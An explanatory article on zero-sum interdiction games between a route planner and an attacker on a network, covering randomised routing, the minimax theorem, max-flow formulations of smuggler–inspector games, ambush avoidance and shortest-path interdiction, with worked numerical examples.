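# Zero-sum interdiction games between a route planner and an attacker on the edges of a graph

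## Why would a vehicle choose its route at random?

An interdiction game is a mathematical model, used in game theory and operations research, of a contest over a network. An operator has to get a vehicle across the network and wants the trip to be quick or cheap. An attacker can place a limited number of resources on the network's roads or links, and each one slows a vehicle that runs into it. The attacker gains whatever the operator loses. In the basic version, both players choose before the trip starts and neither sees the other's choice. The solution is usually for the operator to pick a route at random and for the attacker to pick the places to attack at random.

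A vehicle might choose its route at random to keep an attacker from predicting it. Ordinary route planning looks for the single best route, which makes sense when the hazards are traffic and weather, because they don't move in response to one driver's choice of road, but an attacker does. *Path-Planning Strategies for Ambush Avoidance* (Joseph, 2005) starts with a VIP who drives from home to work at roughly the same time every morning. If the VIP always takes the same road, an attacker who has noticed can succeed every time. *Contested Route Planning* (Černý, Iyengar and Kroer, 2025) points out that even fixed routes chosen with an attacker in mind become predictable after enough trips.

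### The network and the two players

The network is a graph, a set of points (nodes) with links (edges) between pairs of them. On a road map, the nodes are junctions and addresses, and the edges are the stretches of road between them, each with a travel time. A path leads from one start to one destination. A tour leaves a depot, visits every required stop and returns, as a delivery van does.

A pure strategy is one definite choice by a player. The operator's pure strategies are the available paths or, in some models, the available tours, as in the courier game in *A game-theoretic analysis of DoS attacks on driverless vehicles* (Shah and Nagaraja, 2019). The attacker's pure strategies are the sets of edges that the budget allows it to attack. The budget may be a number of units, or a total cost when some edges are more expensive to attack than others.

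A game is zero-sum when the two players' payoffs add up to zero whatever they choose. Each player's payoff is then the other's with the sign changed, so one table of numbers describes the whole game, as Etessami (2026) points out in *2-Player Zero-Sum Games and the Minimax Theorem*. Here each number is the length of the trip, usually in minutes, which the operator wants to minimize and the attacker wants to maximize. The model makes the fairly strong assumption that the attacker has no other aim, such as saving resources for next week.

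### An example with two routes

Suppose a driver has only two ways to get from a warehouse to a shop. Route A takes 10 minutes and route B takes 12. The attacker has one unit and can put it on either route, where it adds 10 minutes for a vehicle that comes that way. The trip then takes this many minutes:

| | Attacker covers A | Attacker covers B |
|---|---|---|
| Operator takes A | 20 | 10 |
| Operator takes B | 12 | 22 |

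If the operator always takes A, an attacker who expects this covers A and the trip takes 20 minutes. If the operator always takes B, the attacker covers B and the trip takes 22 minutes. So the best a fixed route can guarantee is a trip of at most 20 minutes, which is how long A takes when it is attacked.

The attacker has a similar problem. An attacker who always covers A will find the operator on B, at 12 minutes, and one who always covers B will find the operator on A, at 10. The longest time a fixed attack can force is therefore 12 minutes. Fixed choices leave the outcome unsettled between 12 and 20 minutes, because in every box of the table one player would rather switch. If both are on A, for example, the operator wants to switch to B, then the attacker wants to switch to B, then the operator wants to return to A, and so on.

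A player's best response is their best choice against a given strategy of the other player. An equilibrium is a pair of strategies that are best responses to each other. The two-route game has no equilibrium in pure strategies, but it has one in mixed strategies, which are probability distributions over pure strategies.

Let the operator take A with probability p, and B otherwise. The expected trip time is then

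- 20p + 12(1 − p) = 12 + 8p if the attacker covers A,
- 10p + 22(1 − p) = 22 − 12p if the attacker covers B.

The attacker will cover whichever road gives the longer expected trip. Raising p, the probability of taking A, lengthens the expected trip if the attacker covers A and shortens it if the attacker covers B, so the operator minimises the longer of the two by making them equal. That happens when 20p = 10, so p = 0.5, and the expected trip is then 16 minutes whichever road the attacker covers. Any other p lets the attacker make it longer. For example, if the operator takes A, the faster road, on 70% of days, the attacker can raise the expected trip to 17.6 minutes by covering A, and if the operator takes it on only 40% of days, the attacker can raise it to 17.2 minutes by covering B.

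If the attacker covers route A with probability q, the operator's expected time is 20q + 10(1 − q) = 10 + 10q minutes on route A and 12q + 22(1 − q) = 22 − 10q minutes on route B. These are equal when 20q = 12, so q = 0.6, and both are again 16 minutes. The operator can guarantee an expected time of at most 16 minutes, and the attacker can guarantee at least 16, so 16 is the value of the game.

Karlin and Peres (2015), in *Game Theory, Alive*, call this method equalizing payoffs. Each player chooses probabilities that make the other indifferent between the two roads. An attack adds 10 minutes on either road, so covering a road gains the attacker 10 minutes times the chance that the vehicle is on it. To make these gains equal, the operator uses the roads equally often, even though route A is two minutes faster. The attacker offsets that difference by covering A with probability 0.6 and B with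 probability 0.4. This adds 6 expected minutes to the 10-minute road and 4 to the 12-minute road, so both take 16 minutes on average.

The same algebra works for any two routes. If they take a and b minutes, with a the smaller, and an attack adds d, then as long as b − a is less than d:

- the operator takes each route half the time,
- the attacker covers the faster one with probability 1/2 + (b − a)/2d,
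- the value is (a + b + d)/2.

If B is slower than A by d or more, the operator gains nothing by randomising. Driving A under attack is then at least as good as driving B without an attack, so the operator takes A every day and the attacker covers it every day. Randomising helps only when the routes' travel times are close compared with the delay an attack causes.

### The minimax theorem

In 1928 John von Neumann proved that the two guarantees meet in every two-player zero-sum game in which each side has finitely many pure strategies. Let C be the table of costs, with a row for each of the operator's routes and a column for each of the attacker's plans, and let x and y be the operator's and the attacker's mixed strategies. The expected cost is $x^{\mathsf T} C y$, the average of the entries in the table weighted by how likely each one is. Then there is a single number v, the value, with

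$$\min_{x}\max_{y}\; x^{\mathsf T} C y \;=\; v \;=\; \max_{y}\min_{x}\; x^{\mathsf T} C y .$$

On the left side, the operator chooses probabilities first and the attacker responds with the choice that is worst for the operator. On the right side, the attacker chooses first and the operator responds. Responding second can never hurt, so the left side is at least as large as the right. The two sides are in fact equal, though this is not obvious. In the example, they were 20 and 12 with fixed choices, but both are 16 with mixed strategies.

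The theorem applies to route games because, as Černý and colleagues note, a finite graph gives each side finitely many pure strategies. A vehicle could drive round a block any number of times, which would make the number of routes infinite, but every extra loop takes time, so the operator can ignore such routes. A game with infinitely many strategies may have no value. Maurice Sion and Philip Wolfe constructed a zero-sum example in which each player picks a number between 0 and 1. A finite game can still be large, and the theorem guarantees only that a solution exists, not that it can be computed in practice. On Joseph's map of Cambridge, Massachusetts, with 50 street intersections, there were about 450 routes between one origin and one destination and 19,600 ways to place three ambushes.

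In a zero-sum game, a pair of mixed strategies is an equilibrium exactly when both strategies are optimal. This holds exactly when every pure strategy that a player uses with positive probability gives the value of the game against the other player's mix, and no unused strategy does better. Suppose a third road, C, takes 17 minutes even when it isn't attacked. The operator can already expect 16 minutes, so it never uses C and the solution doesn't change. If C takes 15 minutes instead, the operator takes each of the three roads a third of the time, the attacker attacks C with probability about 0.07, and the value falls only to 15 minutes and 40 seconds.

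Larger networks often have several equilibria. *Prospect Theory for Enhanced Cyber-Physical Security of Drone Delivery Systems* (Sanjab, Saad and Başar, 2017) points out that in a zero-sum game, all equilibria have the same expected cost and are interchangeable. If the operator takes a strategy from one equilibrium and the attacker takes one from another, the result is still an equilibrium. So the operator does not need to guess which equilibrium the attacker has in mind, as it might in other kinds of game.

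### What the attacker may know

In *Randomization of threats and promises*, Schelling (1959) described the purpose of randomising in a zero-sum game as stopping the opponent from working out one's choice in advance, whether by reasoning or from "tell-tale regularities of behavior". The opponent may still learn the probabilities, but at the optimum this does not hurt either side. An attacker who watches the warehouse for a year will learn that the vehicle takes route A about half the time, but against a half-and-half operator, covering A and covering B both yield 16 minutes on average. Likewise, an operator who finds out that the attacker covers A with probability 0.6 can expect 16 minutes on either road.

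Because the route is random, modellers can assume a very well-informed attacker. Boidot, Marzuoli and Feron (2014), in *A Complete framework for ambush avoidance in realistic environments*, compute the attacker's plan assuming the attacker knows the probability that a convoy uses each edge. They observe that even after many trips, the attacker can at best learn these probabilities, never the path of a particular convoy. Duyckaerts, Swartz and colleagues (2009), in *Ambush Avoidance in Vehicle Routing*, plan routes for armoured vans and assume that the robber has access to the planning algorithm itself.

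In this example, randomising helps only if the operator can keep each day's route secret. If the route leaks, the attacker covers it, and an operator who takes each route half the time spends 20 minutes on half the days and 22 on the others. The average of 21 minutes is worse than taking A every day and being attacked every day. Guidance from the World Nuclear Transport Institute (WNTI) on moving nuclear material recommends both avoiding regular movement schedules and limiting advance knowledge of the date and route to officials who need it.

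The choice must also be truly random. If the vehicle takes A and B on alternate days, it uses each road half the time, but an attacker who spots the pattern gets the same 21 minutes. Joseph had the impression that most security staff vary the VIP's route by intuition and experience. This is better than not varying it, but people are not very good at being random, and they can't find the right proportions by intuition when there are hundreds of roads.

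The value of the game is an average, so it doesn't limit how long a single trip can take. In the example, when both sides play optimally, the vehicle meets the attacker on half of all trips, and a single trip lasts 10, 12, 20 or 22 minutes. Always taking A keeps every trip to 20 minutes or less, so an operator who cared only about the worst possible trip would stick to A.

The equilibrium mix also guarantees the operator the game's value against the best possible attacker, but it does no better against a bad one. If the attacker covers B every day out of habit, an operator who splits trips evenly between A and B still averages 16 minutes, while always taking A would give 10. Choosing A more often would exploit the habit, but the operator would no longer have the guarantee if the attacker adapted. In *Adversarial Graph Traversal* (Banks, Ceyhan and colleagues, 2026), the traveller instead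 forms beliefs about how the opponent thinks and plans a route based on those beliefs. How well this works depends on how good the beliefs are, so the equilibrium mix is safer for an operator who knows little about the attacker.

### Uses

Researchers have applied models of this kind to convoys and to vans that carry valuables between banks, as well as to couriers and delivery drones. Černý and colleagues developed theirs with the US Office of Naval Research. In Alan Washburn and Kevin Wood's *Two-Person Zero-Sum Games for Network Interdiction* (1995), the route planner is a drug smuggler in Latin America or the Caribbean, and the attacker is law enforcement. Bell's *Games, Heuristics, and Risk Averseness in Vehicle Routing Problems* (2004) applies the game to freight carriers who fear rare and costly incidents of unknown probability. They face no real enemy, and the attacker represents the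 worst case.

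## How has network interdiction research modelled the two sides, and does it matter who moves first?

In the two-route example, neither player sees the other's choice before the trip. Most research on network interdiction instead assumes that one side moves first and the other sees the move before responding. With fixed choices, the order matters a good deal. In the example, the trip takes 12 minutes if the operator can see where the attacker is, and 20 minutes if the attacker can see the route. If the players reveal only the probabilities of their mixed strategies, the order makes no difference.

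### Cutting supply networks

*Network Interdiction under Uncertainty* (Holzmann, 2019) traces network interdiction to the 1960s, when strategists worried about how an adversary such as the Soviet Union might attack road and railway networks. In those models the adversary was the attacker and a public authority was the operator. Many later models reverse the roles, with a government as the attacker and smugglers or traffickers as the operator. The mathematics stays the same, but Holzmann thinks the reversal is a reason to re-examine the assumptions. The early modellers assumed that the attacker had full knowledge of the network, which is a sensible precaution against a hostile army but less obviously right when the attacker is a police force that may not know which roads the smugglers use.

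Most early models dealt with a flow of goods rather than a single vehicle. Each edge has a capacity, say in tonnes per day, and the operator wants to send as much as possible from a start to a destination. A cut is a set of edges whose removal leaves no route from the start to the destination. All the goods that arrive must cross every cut, so the flow can't exceed the smallest total capacity of any cut. The operator can always reach this limit, a result known as the max-flow min-cut theorem.

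*Two-Person Games for Stochastic Network Interdiction* (Nehme, 2009) reviews what attackers do in these models. Wollmer let the attacker remove a fixed number of edges, either to make the largest flow as small as possible or to make the cheapest delivery as expensive as possible. Fulkerson and Harding let the attacker lengthen edges by any amount, at a cost proportional to the lengthening, and showed that this problem is equivalent to an ordinary minimum-cost flow problem.

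Removing whole edges is harder because the attacker has to find the cut that will be smallest after the removals, which may not be the smallest cut at the start. Suppose all the goods must cross one of five roads, which carry 2 tonnes a day each, and then one of two bridges, which carry 11 tonnes and 1 tonne. The roads are the smaller cut, with 10 tonnes against 12. But an attacker who can close only one edge should close the large bridge, which leaves 1 tonne a day, while closing a road leaves 8.

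Kevin Wood's *Deterministic network interdiction* (1993) proved that this problem is strongly NP-complete, even if every edge takes the same effort to remove, so a fast method that works on every network almost certainly doesn't exist. Wollmer had already found one for planar networks, which can be drawn without any edges crossing. Wood also used the link between flows and cuts to write the general problem as an integer program, an optimisation problem with some yes-or-no variables, which standard software can solve when the network isn't too large.

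In all of these models the attacker moves first, and the operator then sends goods through what is left of the network. This order suits damage that everyone can see, such as a broken bridge, but not an inspector who turns up at a different crossing each day.

### A smuggler and an inspector

In *Two-Person Zero-Sum Games for Network Interdiction* (1995), Washburn and Wood made the two sides move at the same time. A smuggler picks a path from a start to a destination while an inspector picks one edge to watch. If the smuggler uses the watched edge e, the inspector detects them with a known probability p<sub>e</sub> that depends on the edge; otherwise the inspector detects nothing. The smuggler wants to minimise the probability of detection, and the inspector wants to maximise it. In the two-route example, the smuggler corresponds to the operator and the inspector to an attacker with one unit,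 but here the payoff is the probability of detection instead of travel time.

Simultaneous games remained unusual for a long time. *Probability Distributions on Partially Ordered Sets and Network Interdiction Games* (2018) still described the existing work as sequential, and cited Washburn and Wood's game as a simultaneous one.

A network can have too many paths for writing out the full table of payoffs to be practical. For example, a trip with 20 stages and a choice of two roads at each has only 40 edges but more than a million paths. Washburn and Wood avoided the table by showing that the game can be converted into a maximum-flow problem, which computers solve quickly even on large networks.

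Start with the smuggler. Let x<sub>e</sub> be the edge-use probability, the chance that the smuggler's random path uses edge e. If the inspector watches e, the chance of detection is p<sub>e</sub>x<sub>e</sub>. An inspector who knows the smuggler's probabilities will watch the edge where this product is largest, so the smuggler wants the largest product to be as small as possible. Call the largest product z. Then

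$$p_e x_e \le z, \quad\text{or}\quad x_e \le \frac{z}{p_e}, \quad\text{for every edge } e.$$

The edge-use probabilities form a flow of one unit. The smuggler leaves the start and reaches the destination with probability 1, and at every junction in between, the chance of arriving equals the chance of leaving. Conversely, given any flow of one unit, the smuggler can produce a random path whose edge-use probabilities match that flow by choosing the next edge at each junction in proportion to each edge's flow. So the smuggler can choose a flow instead of a probability for each path.

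Dividing the flow by z gives a flow of 1/z units in which no edge carries more than 1/p<sub>e</sub>. Minimizing z means maximizing 1/z, so the smuggler needs to find the largest flow in a network where each edge has capacity 1/p<sub>e</sub>. If that flow is F units, the smallest possible z is 1/F, and dividing the flow by F gives the smuggler's best edge-use probabilities. These guarantee that the chance of detection is at most 1/F.

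The inspector uses the smallest cut. By the max-flow min-cut theorem its capacities add up to F. The inspector watches each edge of the cut with probability

$$q_e = \frac{1/p_e}{F},$$

and these probabilities add up to 1. Every path crosses the cut somewhere, and wherever it crosses, the chance of detection is q<sub>e</sub>p<sub>e</sub> = 1/F. A path that crosses the cut more than once only makes things worse for the smuggler. So the inspector can guarantee a detection probability of at least 1/F, the smuggler can guarantee at most 1/F, and the value of the game is 1/F.

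Suppose three separate roads lead from the start to the destination, and the inspector detects a smuggler with probability 0.5 on the first two and with certainty on the third.

| Road | Detection probability | Capacity | Smuggler uses it | Inspector watches it | Detection if both are there, times chance of use |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 2 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.2 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 2 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.2 |
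| 3 | 1 | 1 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 |

The largest flow is 2 + 2 + 1 = 5, so the value is 0.2. The inspector goes least often to the road where inspection works best, because a small chance of meeting the inspector there is enough to deter the smuggler. If the inspector watched each road a third of the time, the smuggler would stay on the first two roads and be detected only a sixth of the time. A smuggler who used each road a third of the time would be detected a third of the time, because the inspector would always watch the third road.

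In this example both sides use the same probabilities because the three roads are also the smallest cut, but this isn't always the case. Suppose the three roads meet before the destination and the last stretch is a bridge where the inspector detects a smuggler with probability 0.25. The bridge has capacity 4, which is less than the roads' total of 5, so it is now the smallest cut. The value rises to 0.25, and the inspector watches the bridge every day. Any mix of roads is optimal for the smuggler if it uses each of the first two at most half the time and the third at most a quarter of the time. If the detection probability on the bridge is only 0.1, its capacity is 10, and the solution is again the one in the table.

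When detection is certain on every edge, all the capacities are 1 and the answer depends only on the shape of the network. *Adversary Games in Secure/Reliable Network Routing* (Calinescu, Kapoor and colleagues, 2012) studies this case with a sender of data packets and an attacker who intrudes on one link. If the smallest cut has r edges, there are r paths that share no edge. The sender chooses among these paths with equal probability, the attacker does the same among the edges of the cut, and the attacker intercepts the packet with probability 1/r. The paper extends the game to a sender who has to connect several pairs of points at once, and shows that this version can still be solved quickly when the attacker chooses a single edge.

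### Ambush games

Another group of researchers arrived at nearly the same mathematics from a different starting point. William Ruckle studied games in which one player crosses a rectangular grid of points from one side to the other and the opponent places barriers in the way. Boidot and colleagues trace the idea to Rufus Isaacs's older game about a duel between a battleship and a bomber. Mathematicians found exact solutions for many versions of the grid game, but Joseph points out that these are difficult to apply to a city's irregular road network.

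Joseph's version, from a thesis that Eric Feron supervised at MIT, works on any network. If the vehicle passes through an ambush at junction j, the operator loses α<sub>j</sub>, and otherwise loses nothing. The operator chooses a flow of one unit that minimises z, subject to α<sub>j</sub> times the probability of passing through j being at most z for every junction j. This is a linear program, meaning that the goal and all the conditions are linear, and standard software solves it routinely. With one ambush, it is the smuggler's problem with losses in place of detection probabilities and junctions in place of roads.

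The thesis has a small example with eight junctions: a start, a destination and two columns of three in between. If every ambush between the two ends costs 1, the best plan passes through each of the six middle junctions with probability 1/3, and the expected loss is 1/3. On the map of Cambridge, Joseph set the loss at each junction equal to its distance from the nearer end of the trip, because the two ends are likely to be well defended. The expected loss was 46.7 with one ambush, 93.5 with two and 138.3 with three. The same routing plan was optimal against one and two ambushes, so the loss doubled. Against three, a slightly different plan was better, and it kept the loss a little below three times the loss from one ambush.

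Such problems often have many optimal plans, and the one found can depend on the solution method. *Planning Random path distributions for ambush games in unstructured environments* (Boidot and Feron, 2012) solved the same eight-junction network with two standard methods. The interior-point method, which approaches the optimum through the middle of the set of feasible plans, gave a plan that randomises over seven routes, while the simplex method, which moves from corner to corner of that set, used only three. Both plans are equally good against an attacker who responds optimally, but Boidot and Feron preferred the one with more routes because it gives the attacker less of a pattern to exploit.

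An optimal plan can also contain loops. A loop only raises the probability of passing through its junctions, which doesn't change the value of the game if the attacker has nothing to gain there. Joseph removes the loops by adding a very small penalty for each edge used.

The loops are one effect of a payoff that counts only losses and so does not penalise distance. Boidot and Feron compared their random plan with two fixed routes on a simulated terrain, the shortest one and one chosen to avoid high-risk places. The attacker's chance of catching the vehicle stayed at 0.33 under the random plan, even after many trips, but rose to 1 for both fixed routes once the attacker had learned them. The expected loss was 1.09 for the random plan, 5.99 for the shortest route and 6.43 for the risk-avoiding one. But the random plan had an average length of 89.57, almost three times the 31.24 of the shortest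 route. When they gave distance a weight of 1% in the objective, the average length dropped to 33.14, though the vehicle then went through a dangerous area more often.

In a later version, Boidot and colleagues let an ambush cover an area instead of a single junction. If the attacker's reach divides the space between start and destination into seven side-by-side areas, the best plan sends the vehicle through each with probability 1/7. This plan changes little when the modeller uses a finer network, which is reassuring when modelling off-road vehicles, because the modeller chooses where the junctions go.

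Travel time differs from detection probabilities and ambush losses because a slow road delays the operator even when nobody attacks it. If both routes in the two-route example took 10 minutes, Washburn and Wood's method would still work. An attack adds 10 minutes, so each road would have capacity 1/10, F would be 0.2 and the expected delay would be 1/F, or 5 minutes. With routes of 10 and 12 minutes, the same method would have the attacker cover each road half the time, and the operator could average 15 minutes by always taking the 10-minute road. To get the full 16 minutes, the attacker has to take ordinary travel times into account and cover the faster road with probability 0.6.

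### When the operator sees the attack first

The best-known model with travel times, shortest-path interdiction, is a leader-follower game. The attacker chooses which edges to attack, the operator sees them and then takes the quickest path through what is left. Israeli and Wood (2002), in *Shortest‐Path Network Interdiction*, let an attack either destroy an edge or lengthen it, and gave the attacker a limited budget. Let c<sub>e</sub> be the normal travel time of edge e and d<sub>e</sub> the delay that an attack adds, and let x<sub>e</sub> be 1 if the attacker attacks e and 0 if not. The attacker solves

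$$\max_{x}\;\min_{\text{paths } P}\;\sum_{e\in P}\left(c_e + d_e x_e\right),$$

where x must stay within the budget. This is a two-level, or bilevel, problem, because the attacker's choice can't be judged without solving the operator's problem first.

Holzmann sets out a standard way to combine the two levels into one. Each junction i gets a number t<sub>i</sub>, intended to be the shortest remaining time from there to the destination, and the destination gets 0. For every edge from i to j, t<sub>i</sub> must be at most t<sub>j</sub> plus the edge's travel time, including any delay. The numbers can then never exceed the true remaining times, and if we make the number at the start as large as possible, it equals the length of the shortest path. This turns the operator's minimisation into a maximisation, and since the attacker is also maximising, both can go into a single program.

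For the two-route example the program is short. Call the number at the start t:

- t ≤ 10 + 10x<sub>A</sub>
- t ≤ 12 + 10x<sub>B</sub>
- x<sub>A</sub> + x<sub>B</sub> ≤ 1, with each x equal to 0 or 1.

t can be 12 if the attacker covers A, but only 10 if the attacker covers B. So the attacker covers A, the operator sees this and takes B, and the trip takes 12 minutes.

On a real network the program can be very large, and shortest-path interdiction is NP-hard. Israeli and Wood developed methods that split the program into two parts and alternate between them. The main problem chooses the best attack against the paths found so far, and the second problem finds the operator's quickest path against that attack and adds it to the list. The main problem gives an upper limit on what the attacker can achieve, because the real operator has more paths to choose from than the list contains. The travel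 time of each new path gives a lower limit, because the attacker can force at least that time by using the same attack. The search ends when the two limits meet.

In the two-route example, the operator takes A when there is no attack, so the lower limit is 10. Against A alone, the best attack is to cover it, which gives an upper limit of 20. The operator responds with B, which raises the lower limit to 12. With both paths on the list, the best attack is still to cover A, the upper limit drops to 12, and the search stops. Israeli and Wood add a rule that speeds up the search. If the operator's best path against some attack takes 12 minutes, any attack that forces a longer time must hit at least one edge of that path, since otherwise the operator could still take it in 12 minutes. The rule may exclude an optimal attack, but only if the search has already found one that is just as good. In their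 tests, the decomposition methods were orders of magnitude faster than solving the whole program directly.

The model is still in use. For example, *Decision-Focused Learning in Network Interdiction Games* (Hartmann and Naghizadeh, 2026) applies it to an evader who has to estimate the travel costs from data.

A visible attack is harder to compute than Washburn and Wood's hidden inspector because the last line of the short program above allows each x to be only 0 or 1. If x could be any fraction, the attacker would set x<sub>A</sub> = 0.6 and x<sub>B</sub> = 0.4, and both limits on t would be 16. The problem would then be a linear program, which is quick to solve, like Fulkerson and Harding's problem. The fractions can represent either a visible attack that adds 6 minutes to one road and 4 to the other, or the probabilities that a hidden attacker with one unit attacks each road. If delays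 add up along a route, the operator's expected time is the same in both cases.

### What it is worth to move second

For fixed choices, the three orders of play in the two-route example give three different results:

| What the players see | What they do | Expected trip |
|---|---|---|
| The operator sees where the attacker is | The attacker covers A, the operator takes B | 12 minutes |
| Neither sees the other's choice | Both randomise | 16 minutes |
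| The attacker sees the operator's route | The operator takes A, the attacker covers A | 20 minutes |

The attacker gains 4 minutes by hiding the placement, and the operator saves 4 minutes by hiding the route. An attacker whose placement is visible shouldn't randomise, and neither should an operator whose route leaks. When the placement is visible, covering A with probability 0.6 gives an average trip of only 11.2 minutes, while covering A every day forces 12.

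Nehme gives a short proof that moving second never hurts in a zero-sum game. Suppose the operator moves first and chooses x<sub>1</sub>, and the attacker's best response is y<sub>1</sub>. In another game the attacker moves first and chooses y<sub>2</sub>, and the operator's best response is x<sub>2</sub>. Write C(x, y) for the cost. Then

$$C(x_1,y_1)\;\ge\;C(x_1,y_2)\;\ge\;C(x_2,y_2).$$

The first step holds because y<sub>1</sub> is the attacker's best response to x<sub>1</sub>, and the second because x<sub>2</sub> is the operator's best response to y<sub>2</sub>. So the cost is at least as high when the operator leads as when the attacker leads.

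Mixed strategies close the gap, so it makes no difference who announces first, as long as the outcome of the day's draw stays secret. In the example, each side can safely reveal its optimal probabilities. If the operator announces first, the attacker can answer with the 0.6 and 0.4 mix, so no announcement gets the operator below 16 minutes. If the attacker announces first, the operator can answer by tossing a coin, so no announcement gets the attacker above 16.

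The minimax theorem guarantees the same for any finite table of costs, and Nehme proves it with linear programs. One program finds the operator's best mix to announce, and another finds the attacker's. The two programs are duals, so they have the same optimal value, and solving either one also gives the other player's probabilities.

This only works if the two sides' interests are exactly opposed. In other games a player can do better by revealing their strategy, as Nehme notes about a model of defence against terrorism and natural disasters. The best probabilities can also be hard to find. Holzmann studies an attacker who can attack the same edge several times and an operator who sees only the attack probabilities, as passengers might learn how often inspectors check tickets on a line but not where they are today. If the cost of an edge doesn't rise in proportion to the number of attacks,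 finding the best probabilities can be strongly NP-hard.

Hiding a route is valuable because a single vehicle has no other way to hedge. An operator shipping goods can also hedge by dividing the load, and *On the power of randomization in network interdiction* (Bertsimas, Nasrabadi and Orlin, 2013) analyses this case. Suppose 100 small roads, each with a capacity of 1 tonne, lead to a junction, and two wide bridges lead from the junction to a town. The attacker can close one edge. If the operator sees which one before sending anything, the attacker gains nothing by closing a bridge, because all the goods can take the other. The attacker therefore closes a small road, and 99 tonnes arrive. If the operator has to commit first, the best plan is to send 50 tonnes over each bridge. The attacker then closes one bridge, and 50 tonnes arrive.

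An attacker who doesn't see the plan can do just as well by tossing a coin to choose a bridge, because half of the goods arrive on average however the operator divides them. Bertsimas and colleagues prove that, in flow games generally, an attacker who randomises does as well as one who knows exactly how the operator has routed the goods. The operator can already spread the goods over many paths, so it gains nothing by randomising or hiding its plan. They also show that if the attacker can remove Γ edges, randomising instead of making a fixed choice that the operator sees can reduce the flow by a factor of at most Γ + 1, which is 2 in the bridge example. The operator of a single vehicle does gain from secrecy, because the vehicle can't be split across several paths.

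The best place for an attack can depend on whether the route planner can see it. Nehme studies radiation detectors at border crossings and first assumes that smugglers of nuclear material know where the detectors are. The smugglers can then drive around them, so a few detectors on a long border help little until they close off a whole stretch. In a model of 136 road crossings into the United States from Canada and Mexico, the best places for ten perfectly reliable detectors were along the Great Lakes, where the gaps between crossings are long. With eleven detectors, it was better to cover every Mexican crossing east of Big Bend in Texas instead. The smugglers' chance of getting through fell sharply at 34 detectors, enough to cover the entire Mexican border.

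The simultaneous game fits if smugglers can't tell which crossings have a detector. Nehme suggests arranging this by putting identical boxes at every crossing and real detectors in only some of them. The thesis also contains an intermediate game, in which smugglers see some of the detectors but not others, for cases such as decoys or upgraded detectors that look like the old ones.

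## How is delay turned into a payoff?

Each number in the payoff table comes from a rule that assigns the attacker a payoff for a given route and attack. In the two-route example, the payoff was the travel time, plus 10 minutes if the vehicle met the attacker. Other rules suit other situations, such as when a drone is destroyed or a parcel is worthless after noon, and they can change both players' best plans.

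### Adding up the delays

As in shortest-path interdiction, c<sub>e</sub> is the normal travel time of edge e and d<sub>e</sub> the extra delay from an attack. Let f<sub>e</sub> be 1 if the route uses the edge and 0 if not, and let y<sub>e</sub> be 1 if the attacker covers it and 0 if not. The additive payoff is then

$$\text{cost} = \sum_{e}\left(c_e f_e + d_e f_e y_e\right).$$

Černý and colleagues use this form. It assumes that the vehicle always gets through eventually, that it keeps to its route after a hit, and that the delay from an attack doesn't depend on how many others the vehicle has already met. The delay can also be a penalty for danger, in which case the modeller decides how many minutes of driving one unit of danger is worth.

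The average of a sum is the sum of the averages, so we can work out the expected cost one edge at a time. The only term that involves both players is f<sub>e</sub>y<sub>e</sub>, which is 1 when the vehicle uses an attacked edge. If the two sides draw their plans independently, this happens with probability x<sub>e</sub>q<sub>e</sub>, where x<sub>e</sub> is the edge-use probability and q<sub>e</sub> the attack probability. So

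$$\text{expected cost} = \sum_{e} x_e\left(c_e + d_e q_e\right).$$

In the two-route example, this gives 0.5 × (10 + 6) + 0.5 × (12 + 4) = 16 minutes, as before. The formula fails if the draws aren't independent. For example, if the route leaks, the attacker is always on the right road and the true average is 21 minutes. The formula still gives 16 because the attacker covers each road half the time.

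The expected travel time depends only on how likely the route is to use each edge, so very different plans can be equally good. Suppose a trip has two stages, each with a north road and a south road. Every road takes 15 minutes, and an attack adds 10. The operator could toss a coin to pick the first road, then stay on that side, switch sides, or toss again for the second stage. All three plans use each road half the time. If the attacker covers both north roads, the expected trip is 40 minutes under every plan.

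Working with edge probabilities simplifies the problem greatly, because there are usually far fewer edges than routes. For fixed attack probabilities q<sub>e</sub>, the operator looks for the shortest path in a network where edge e has length c<sub>e</sub> + d<sub>e</sub>q<sub>e</sub>. The modeller must still check that some mixed strategy produces the edge probabilities. *Probability Distributions on Partially Ordered Sets and Network Interdiction Games* studies the more general question of whether a probability distribution over sets exists that meets given conditions.

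If the attacker can hit the same edge more than once, the simplification holds only when each extra hit adds the same delay. In an example from Holzmann, a road has cost 3.9 with no attack, 4.8 with one and 11.1 with two. If the attacker independently places each of two units on this road with probability 0.5, the road gets one attack on average, but its expected cost is 6.15 rather than 4.8, because both units land there a quarter of the time. If the attacker instead always places the two units together, on this road half the time and elsewhere otherwise, the average is still one attack but the expected cost is 7.5.

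### Sending the vehicle back to the start

A fixed delay doesn't describe a delivery drone that an attacker destroys on the way. The vendor has to send another one from the warehouse, so the loss is larger the farther the drone had flown. Sanjab and colleagues built a payoff around this in 2017. Let f(D) be the flying time to the customer, f(n) the time to a danger point n on the route, and p the probability that an attack there succeeds. They assume that after a successful attack the police clear the route, so the replacement takes the same route safely. The expected delivery time when the attacker is at n is

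$$p\,[f(n) + f(D)] + (1-p)\,f(D) = f(D) + p\,f(n).$$

Sanjab, Saad and Başar (2019), in *A Game of Drones*, removed the police, so the attacker can hit the replacement too, and the one after that. They also added a re-handling time t<sub>a</sub>, which the operator needs to notice the loss and get a new drone ready. If the attacker destroys k drones before one gets past, the delivery takes

$$T_k = f(D) + k\,[f(n) + t_a], \quad\text{with probability } p^k(1-p).$$

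Let m be the average number of drones lost. With probability p the operator loses one and is then back in the same position as at the start, so m = p(1 + m), which gives m = p/(1 − p). The expected delivery time is therefore

$$f(D) + \frac{p}{1-p}\,[f(n) + t_a].$$

Suppose a 30-minute trip has a danger point at minute 12, an attack there succeeds with probability 0.5, and re-handling takes 6 minutes. The 2017 formula, which ignores re-handling, gives 30 + 0.5 × 12 = 36 minutes. The 2019 formula gives 30 + 1 × (12 + 6) = 48 minutes. Re-handling accounts for 3 of the 12 extra minutes, since including it in the 2017 formula would give 30 + 0.5 × (12 + 6) = 39 minutes. The other 9 come from the risk to the replacements.

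The two formulas move further apart as attacks become more reliable:

| Success probability | Replacement flies safely (2017) | Every attempt can be hit (2019) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 32.4 minutes | 34.5 minutes |
| 0.5 | 36 minutes | 48 minutes |
| 0.8 | 39.6 minutes | 102 minutes |

In this example, the 2017 figure never exceeds 42 minutes, while the 2019 figure grows without limit. If an attacker is certain to be at a danger point where 80% of attacks succeed, the operator should accept a detour of up to 9.6 minutes to avoid it under the 2017 assumptions, and up to 72 minutes under the 2019 ones.

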